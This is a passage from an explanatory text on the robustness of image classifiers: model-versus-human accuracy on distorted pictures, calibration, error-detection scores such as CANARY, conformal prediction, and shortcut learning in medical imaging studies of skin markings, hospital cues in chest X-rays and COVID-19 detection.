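| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
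| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best models beat the best people by about 12 points on average. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, is far behind everyone. The paper calls the best models' lead a paradigm shift, since only a few years earlier people were far better than any model at recognising distorted pictures.

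The human figures come from a small group. Each student saw 600 pictures with only two kinds of distortion, so about six people saw each kind. The "best person" average must therefore combine results from different people.

The models' lead on shapes and stickers may also be unreliable, because two tables in the paper are inconsistent. One table gives the transformer ViT-H 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its scores at each intensity in another table average 12.3% on shapes and 45.4% on stickers. Without those two distortions, EVA-02 still leads the best people by 70.9% to 63.9%. Without the checkerboard as well, they are about level at 63.3% and 64.0%, and the average person scores 55.1%. So the best models match the best people when a distortion scrambles the picture, and clearly beat them when it only changes the brightness.

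Even the lightest sticker distortion hides about two thirds of the object, and the heaviest hides 92%. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models then use the background that is still visible. That would fit the finding that networks can often name an object after it has been removed from the picture, and some of the models' success here may therefore come from this shortcut.

The pictures contain more information than either people or models normally use. After further training on ImageNet pictures with these six distortions, ViT-H's average rose from 57% to 88%. The distortions were no longer unusual for the model after this training, so its score shows only that the test is solvable.

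It is harder to establish how unusual the distortions are for the original models. Li, Klein and colleagues compared the features of the test pictures with those of LAION's pictures and found a distance of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models score lower on LAION-C, but a test can be hard because it destroys information, not only because it is unfamiliar. The two leading models, EVA-G and EVA-02, were trained on collections of about 30 and 38 million pictures, while the best models trained directly on web collections of 400 million or more scored about 57 to 58%, only just ahead of the best people.

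### Distorted pictures and rare ones

LAION-C distorts ImageNet photographs that have typical subjects, poses and framing, so it doesn't test unusual subjects such as a penguin in a sweater. The vision models in the table had all trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures at some stage, so only the distortion was new. The broad categories also hide many mistakes, since a model that mistakes a penguin for a duck can still correctly answer "bird".

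There is only weak evidence that robustness to damaged images comes with robustness to rare scenes. Taori and colleagues found that a model's robustness to artificial changes is at most weakly related to its robustness to natural ones. Their models predate CLIP, but the two kinds of robustness also differ in CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

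Direct tests on rare scenes give mixed results. The 2024 Gemini models named rotated objects about as well as people did, but CLIP became less accurate as objects were pasted onto less suitable backgrounds.

Even a change of camera and lighting can cause severe failures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, including image-text models, on photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. The photographs were taken under 216 different conditions. In the worst conditions, the models' average accuracy was below 20%, although a few models may have done much better.

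Wei and colleagues also found that artificial damage helped identify which pictures would fail in the new photographs. For each model, they ranked the pictures by how much probability the right label kept under 18 artificial corruptions. In the milder conditions, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked pictures by the model's confidence in the original. In the worst print conditions, where failures were most common, the ranking based on corruptions was hardly better than chance.

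### Do models and people fail on the same pictures?

A model can match people's accuracy and still make different mistakes. Radford and colleagues asked five people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in 3,669 photographs, and the breeds that were hardest for CLIP tended to be the hardest for people too. This is a loose test of whether they make the same mistakes, because CLIP and people could find the same breed difficult but misidentify different photographs of it.

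Error consistency, the measure used earlier for rotated objects, shows how closely a model's errors match people's, picture by picture. A score of 1 would mean failing on exactly the same pictures. On LAION-C, no model scored much above 0.45, about the same range as older models on older tests, even though the newer models were far more accurate. When GPT-4o was wrong about a picture covered in stickers, it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the object underneath.

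Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that such comparisons are misleading unless they take account of how hard the pictures are. On easy pictures there are few mistakes to compare, and on hopeless ones everybody guesses. They reanalysed an existing set of human answers to pictures with 65 combinations of distortion and strength, such as blur, low contrast and noise. Four people had answered for each combination. The difficulty score is

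$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

where $\bar{l}_{d}$ and $\bar{l}_{u}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, on the logit scale, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. A score of −3 means that people did three standard deviations worse than usual. The scores fell into four groups, and in the hardest one people were only guessing, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with models.

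They measured two kinds of agreement: error consistency, and how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, for instance if a person and a model both took a blurred penguin for a bottle. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people.

Vision-language models made the most human-like mistakes overall. On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks made mistakes that were about as human-like, while those of vision transformers were less so, even though transformers were often more accurate. On very difficult pictures, transformers' mistakes were as human-like as those of vision-language models, but convolutional networks' mistakes had almost nothing in common with people's.

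Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to the agreement among people. In their detailed results, however, several models came near the human level on moderately difficult pictures when agreement was measured by which wrong answers were chosen. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, both trained on pictures and text, so the study doesn't cover newer systems that can answer questions about an image. It also can't separate the effect of language from that of the training pictures, and Fang and colleagues had found that the pictures matter far more for robustness.

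People and models make different mistakes, so a person checking a model's answers can catch errors that a second, similar model would repeat. But the person can't tell from how easy a picture looks whether the model is likely to get it right.

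## Can a classifier tell that an input is unusual?

A person checking a model's answers would have much less to do if the model flagged its own likely mistakes. Low confidence can't be relied on as that flag, because softmax divides 100% among the labels on the list without measuring how unfamiliar the picture is. The hypothetical classifier described at the start, for example, gave "sweater" 74% for the dressed penguin.

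A classifier can be more confident about an unfamiliar picture than about an ordinary one. Its last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the picture's features. If a strange picture produces the same features as an ordinary penguin but twice as strong, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 8, 4 and 2 (ignoring any constant terms), and the probability of "penguin" rises from 84% to 98%.

Real networks behave similarly. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images from notMNIST, a dataset with no digits. Most of the methods they tried still produced highly confident answers.

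### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ test pictures into groups $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

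Suppose a classifier is 90% confident on each of 600 pictures and gets 85% of them right, and is 60% confident on each of another 400 and gets 50% of them right. Its calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

A classifier can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores are no use for finding its mistakes. For example, a classifier that is right 96% of the time and reports 96% confidence on every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

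The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out pictures. Changing $T$ changes the probabilities but never the top label. With $T = 2$, the dressed penguin's 74% for "sweater" falls to 54%. The ordinary penguin's 84% also falls, to 63%, because the same $T$ applies to every picture.

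### What happens to calibration under shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures with 80 distortions (16 kinds at 5 strengths). Temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures, worked well for mild distortions and much less well for strong ones. The table gives calibration errors across the 80 distortions. Dropout here means averaging many predictions from one network, each made with random units switched off. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starts.

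| | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size alone, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortions. Most of the gain came from the first five members, but five networks take five times the computation of one.

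*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent network designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the recent networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of pictures with a calibration error of 0.094, so its average confidence must have been around 77%. On distorted pictures, its accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so its calibration error shrank.

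This apparent robustness comes from two errors that partly cancel each other. ConvNeXt is underconfident on ordinary pictures, which offsets some of its overconfidence on unusual ones. Temperature scaling raises its confidence, which cuts its calibration error on ordinary pictures to 0.016 but removes that offset. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks get them wrong, the recalibrated ConvNeXt was worse calibrated than the original. Temperature scaling also increased EVA's calibration error by 0.034 at the highest distortion strength.

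The margin also depends on the training data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions, every design showed the old pattern again, and calibration error rose along with classification error as the researchers distorted the pictures.

The largest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, uses real changes instead of artificial distortions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks, including classifying wildlife pictures from new places and mammograms from new scanners. Ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models were the best calibrated. Methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simple ones.

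For single networks, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration set. No label is right for those pictures, so including them probably lowers confidence on all inputs. That would fit the study's finding that better calibration on shifted data often comes with worse calibration on ordinary data.

When the shift is severe, recalibrating on clean pictures may not help. In tests on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.400 under heavy cloud before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. An ensemble helped only partly.

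### Four scores

Confidence is only one of the numbers a program can use to decide whether to trust an answer. In the research on this problem it is called maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x)$$

The energy score uses the size of the scores as well as the gaps between them:

$$F(z) = -\ln \sum_c \exp(z_c)$$

Lower energy means stronger evidence for the labels as a whole. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 for "penguin", "duck" and "sweater" give "penguin" a probability of 91%, and so do scores of 6, 3 and 3. The first set has an energy of −3.1 and the second −6.1, so a picture with the first set of scores counts as less familiar. The ordinary penguin has an energy of −4.2, and the dressed one has an energy of −3.3.

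A third approach ignores the labels' scores and asks how far the picture's features $\phi(x)$, taken just before the last layer, are from those of the training pictures. One version uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training picture. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad d_M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

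The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how training features vary around their class averages, so a deviation counts for less in directions where ordinary pictures vary a lot.

With several networks, a program can also measure how much they disagree. A common formula compares the entropy $H$ (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of the averaged prediction with the average entropy of the $M$ separate predictions:

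$$D(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If one network assigns 90% to "sweater" and 10% to "penguin", and another does the reverse, the average is 50% each and $D$ is 0.37. If both networks assign 50% to each, the average is the same but $D$ is 0. Disagreement is well suited to detecting errors that vary with the random seed, as many on ObjectNet do. It doesn't help when all the networks have learned the same shortcut, because they will then all predict "sweater".

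### An unknown class or a wrong answer?

Researchers use these scores for two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is detecting an image from a class the classifier wasn't trained on, like the puffin in the earlier example. The other is predicting an error on an image from a class it was trained on, like the penguin in a sweater.

A score can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but bad at detecting wrong answers. Suppose a classifier correctly names a penguin seen from behind. The picture's features may still be far from those of most training pictures. If they are, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the picture, and a person would spend time confirming a correct answer. The classifier could also mislabel an ordinary picture of a duck that looks like a penguin, and the detector would miss the error because the picture's features are close to those of training pictures.

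Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well such scores predict errors on known classes. They tested each network on 75 artificially damaged versions of ImageNet's validation pictures, plus ImageNet-A and the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is scored as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

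| | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to $k$-th neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

Plain confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones than all three scores developed for unknown classes. On the vision transformer, the two distance scores do worse than guessing, because they rank wrong answers as slightly more familiar than right ones. The comparison covers only scores from a single trained network, not ensembles.

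### CANARY

Confidence still misses some information, because it reduces hundreds of features to one number. In the vision transformer above, features can change in 767 of 768 directions without affecting confidence, at least when the changes are small. Shin and Kim looked in those directions for information that would improve error prediction. Most of what feature distances measure was redundant, because confidence already reflects how well the classes separate. The useful part was whether the part of the features that doesn't affect confidence looks typical of the class the network chose.

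Their method, CANARY, needs no further training of the network:

1. It takes the features of all training pictures that the network classifies correctly and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It removes these directions, leaving a residual $r(x)$ for each picture.
2. For a new picture, it measures the distance from $r(x)$ to its 100th nearest neighbour among training pictures of the predicted class.
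3. It turns the distance into a rank $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation pictures that lie further from their own class. It ranks confidence in the same way to get $s_m$.
4. It combines the two with a weight $w$, tuned on ordinary validation pictures:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

If the network labels the dressed penguin "sweater", CANARY compares its residual with those of training photographs of sweaters. Suppose the confidence ranks at 0.30 and the beak and feet make the residual so odd that it ranks at 0.02. With $w = 0.8$, the result is −1.75. An ordinary sweater photograph with the same confidence and a residual rank of 0.50 gets −1.10, so the penguin would go to a person sooner. (These numbers are invented, apart from the weight, which is the one chosen for two of the five networks.)

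The paper's main result is that CANARY consistently matched or improved on plain confidence. It did so in 382 of 385 comparisons (77 tests on each of five networks) by the main measure, which is based on the error rate among accepted pictures, and in 379 by AUROC, where its worst loss was 0.0002. But 375 of the comparisons used artificially damaged pictures, and the average gains in AUROC were small, from about 0.001 to 0.009 depending on the network. Gains were larger for networks whose confidence was a poorer guide to begin with. The largest was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

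ObjectNet, with its household objects in random poses, is a better test for unusual pictures. Shin and Kim kept it out of the main comparison and tested 20 scores on it, with these AUROC values:

| Network | Confidence alone | CANARY | Best of the 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| Swin-B | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.822 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
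| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

CANARY was never worse than confidence here, but it was the best score on only one network, EfficientNet-B4. Another score was ahead by only 0.0003 on ViT-B/16, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance did better on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. That variant isn't a safe replacement, because it was no better than guessing in the main tests on the vision transformer. CANARY's advantage is that it rarely does harm, which matters when nobody knows in advance what kind of shift to expect. But with an AUROC of 0.82, a wrong answer still gets a better score than a right one in almost one pair out of five.

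Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the picture looks typical of the wrong class, because its residual will look typical too. A close-up of a penguin whose sweater fills most of the frame could be such a case. They also haven't proved that the method will always do at least as well as confidence, and they leave medical images to future work.

A similar method for vision-language models shows that feature distances can make uncertainty estimates worse. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) described the image features of each class by a bell-shaped distribution, measured how well a new picture fitted its predicted class, and averaged the result with CLIP's confidence. This raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.862 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but lowered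 it from 0.761 to 0.688 on ImageNet-A. The method relies on new pictures having features like those of the training pictures, so it is weakest on unusual ones. CANARY did slightly better than confidence alone on ImageNet-A, perhaps because it gives confidence most of the weight, though the two studies used different networks.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It guarantees that the set will contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%, even if the classifier is inaccurate.

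The procedure needs $n$ labelled calibration pictures that played no part in training. For each one, it computes how badly the classifier did on the correct label $y_i$:

$$a_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

It sorts these values from lowest to highest. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, it takes the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $q$. The set for a new picture then contains every label whose probability is high enough:

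$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q\,\}$$

With 999 calibration pictures and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 950th lowest value. If the new picture comes from the same mix as the calibration pictures, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the sets it returns are large. A program can abstain when the set contains more than one label.

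The promise concerns the average over all pictures. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. The classifier gives the dressed penguin 74% for "sweater" and 16% for "penguin", so the set contains only "sweater". This set is wrong, but the program would not abstain because the set has only one label. The promise still holds, because it allows 5% of sets to omit the right label. If 97% of pictures are typical and their sets contain the right label 97% of the time, the overall rate is about 95% even if the sets for unusual pictures contain it only 30% of the time.

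When the mix of pictures changes, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new picture's value is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. If half the pictures are unusual and the two rates stay the same, the sets contain the right label only about 64% of the time. Under covariate shift, giving more weight to calibration pictures of the kinds that have become common can restore the guarantee, if it is known how much more common each kind has become. Like the same correction in training, this fails for kinds that are missing from the calibration set.

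### How many errors does abstention catch?

In the same invented mix as in the first accuracy table, 1,000 images would include 970 typical and 30 unusual ones. If the classifier is again right on 98% of the typical images and 30% of the unusual ones, it makes about 40 errors, 19 on typical images and 21 on unusual ones. The program refers the 50 images with the lowest scores to a person and accepts its own answers on the other 950. The benefit depends on how many of the errors are among those 50.

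| Errors among the 50 referred | Errors left among the other 950 | Error rate on those 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (images referred at random) | 38 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 37 | 3.9% |
| 15 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 40 (a perfect score) | 0 | 0% |

The person's workload is the same in every row. A score that catches only three errors is barely better than drawing lots, and 47 of the 50 referrals are then images the classifier had got right. (How abstention performs in radiology is a question for the discussion of safe use in a clinic.)

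Detecting unusual images would be enough when the classifier is wrong on most of them, as it is in this example. If a score picked out all 30 unusual images and the other 20 referrals were random, the person would see about 21 errors, and the error rate on the remaining images would be 2.0%. If the classifier were right on 90% of the unusual images, the same 30 referrals would catch only three errors.

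A fixed number of referrals also fails when unusual images become common. If they make up half of the 1,000, the classifier makes 360 errors. Even if all 50 referrals are errors, 310 (33%) of the other 950 answers are wrong. A fixed cut-off on the score would let the number of referrals grow, but only if the score is lower on the images that the classifier gets wrong. With a cut-off of 70% confidence, the penguin that the classifier calls a sweater with 74% confidence would still not be referred.

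## What goes wrong when medical images vary?

Viewpoint, occlusion and clutter also vary in medical images. When a patient is too ill to stand, for example, a technician takes the X-ray in bed using a portable machine, often with tubes and cables lying across the patient's chest. Radiologists read such X-rays every day, but a classifier trained mostly on X-rays of standing patients may do badly on them.

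| Difficulty | In a photograph | In a medical image |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | A penguin from behind | How the patient lies or stands, and the direction of the beam |
| Covering | A sweater | Implants, tubes and dressings |
| Clutter | Other objects in the room | Markers, rulers, ink on the skin, a second disease |

An X-ray's projection is the direction of its beam. In a posterior-anterior (PA) chest X-ray the beam enters through the back, and in an anterior-posterior (AP) one it enters through the chest, which makes the heart look larger. A single projection can also leave out information. In *Performance of deep learning to detect mastoiditis using multiple conventional radiographs*, networks trained to detect infection in the bone behind the ear generally did better with both a front and a side view than with either alone.

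An X-ray adds up everything the beam passes through, so a plastic tube only partly hides the lung behind it. Metal blocks most of the beam and hides much more. Both also add their own patterns to the image, as the sweater does.

Medical images vary in three further ways. Scanners produce images with different contrast and sharpness, which is a covariate shift. Hospitals treat different patients, so a disease can be common at one site and rare at another, and the patients may also differ in age and how ill they are. Doctors at different sites may disagree about what counts as pneumonia, which is a concept shift. Moving a classifier to a new hospital usually changes several of these at once.

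### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A medical classifier often looks for a single disease. It gives each image a score and flags the patient if the score is above a threshold. Two measures describe the result:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{ill patients flagged}}{\text{all ill patients}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{healthy patients not flagged}}{\text{all healthy patients}}$$

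("Healthy" here means only that the patient doesn't have the disease in question.)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and that the classifier flags 45 of them along with 95 of the other 950. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but only 45 of the 140 flagged patients, or 32%, have a collapsed lung. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the positive predictive value would be 90% at the same sensitivity and specificity.

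Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in earlier sections, avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{ill}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{ill}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

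Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, even if it pushes every healthy patient over the threshold. A classifier can therefore have a high AUC and a useless threshold.

### Ink around a mole

Surgeons mark skin with violet ink before they operate. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths.

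The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin beside them. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
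| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Because the mole is the same in every row, this is an unusually clean test of a shortcut. The ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUC fell by only about 0.05 because the ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, leaving their ranking mostly intact.

The researchers suggest that ink was common in the training pictures of melanomas. Doctors mark the moles they are worried about, so ink would then have been a good cue in training. The researchers could not confirm this from the test.

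Cropped pictures also gave fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink. Other things around the mole may have misled the network too, or cropping may have helped by making the mole fill more of the frame, as with ObjectNet's bananas. The errors in this test would lead to unnecessary operations rather than missed cancers. The test included only 23 melanomas, too few to establish whether the network misses more of them when there is no ink.

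### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Ink is easy to see and avoid. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied cues that cover the whole image. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

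The team trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. Every test used patients who had not appeared in training. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

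The best-known result is in the bottom row, where the AUC falls from 0.931 on pooled patients from the two training sites to 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when the team tested it on each training site separately. It did no worse in Indiana than at either of those sites.

Pooling raises the AUC because it lets a model earn credit for telling the hospitals apart. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. The program ranks a pair correctly if the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and gets half credit if both are from the same hospital:

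$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues scored such a ranking and got 0.861.

When the team trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but covering them would not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from. The researchers divided the picture into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

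A network can identify the hospital, but that doesn't prove that a pneumonia classifier does so. To test this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
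|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on pooled patients. In Indiana, all four unbalanced models scored lower than the balanced one. This suggests that relying on the hospital reduced the models' ability to find pneumonia, though Indiana had only 39 cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

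The problem remains even when a model is trained for use at one hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without error in more than 6,000 X-rays. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department stored its pictures with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the type of machine as a cue for pneumonia.

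### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

During the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The teams often took their training images of infected patients from one collection and those of everyone else from another. Any difference between the collections, medical or not, then predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their first dataset combined the NIH's 112,120 X-rays, all counted as negative, with 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with negatives from one hospital and positives from several. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new pictures from it but lost half their predictive performance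 on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish pictures also did much worse on the first dataset, although the team had expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

They checked other explanations for the drop. Performance also dropped with simpler models, so an overly flexible network wasn't the cause. Another possible explanation was that a positive label meant different things in the two datasets, since X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

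To find the cues, they swapped the left-or-right marker of a positive X-ray with that of a negative one. The swap changed the log-odds of COVID-19 by −5.63 for the positive picture and +13.85 for the negative one. An increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million:

$$e^{13.85} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

The paper's reported significance level implies that only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised the negative picture's score by more. The test used only one pair of X-rays, so the size of the effect may not be typical. In a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive training images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

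DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw COVID-negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the markers and borders of the images, so the classifier could have used these shortcuts as well as the real sign.

Some shortcuts can still work at a new hospital. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the X-ray projection could still do so on the other dataset. If ill patients at both hospitals are more often men, or more often have AP X-rays, a classifier could use those cues to pass an external test. The paper concludes that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the researchers showed that networks could recognise such cues in the other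 dataset but didn't measure how much the COVID-19 classifiers used them.

Whether a model can rely on shortcuts depends partly on how its dataset was put together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that respond to only one image property, such as sharpness, to test whether that property could separate patients with COVID-19 from the rest. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from one of those three, and shortcuts appeared once they had combined these images with negatives from elsewhere. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts such as positioning and text on the image are a major reason why a review found few clinically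 usable models a year into the pandemic.

### Refried beans

A COVID-19 classifier could have used real signs of disease, but Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose questions for which a knee X-ray should contain no direct evidence. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of knee disease. The networks did better than they should have, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes their accuracy on refried beans as moderate.

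The likely route runs through the clinic. If people near one clinic eat more beans than people near another, a network that can tell the clinics' machines apart can predict diet. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, names differences in equipment and site markers among the cues. (A knee also reveals something about a person's age, sex and weight, and these are related to diet. Not every correct answer need come from the equipment.)

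Attempts to remove the cues helped only slightly, because the networks learned to use others. They could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Nobody would use the bean predictor, but if a network predicted a plausible disease from the same cues with the same accuracy, researchers might mistake it for a discovery.

The problem may spread as developers build many medical tools on one large pretrained model. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in such a model's features can pass to every tool that uses them.

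### Patients without a chest drain

A classifier can also fail on a particular kind of patient within its ordinary test set, even when researchers haven't changed the picture or the hospital. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and the overall score can hide poor performance on one of them, as it did for the unusual images in the 96% example.

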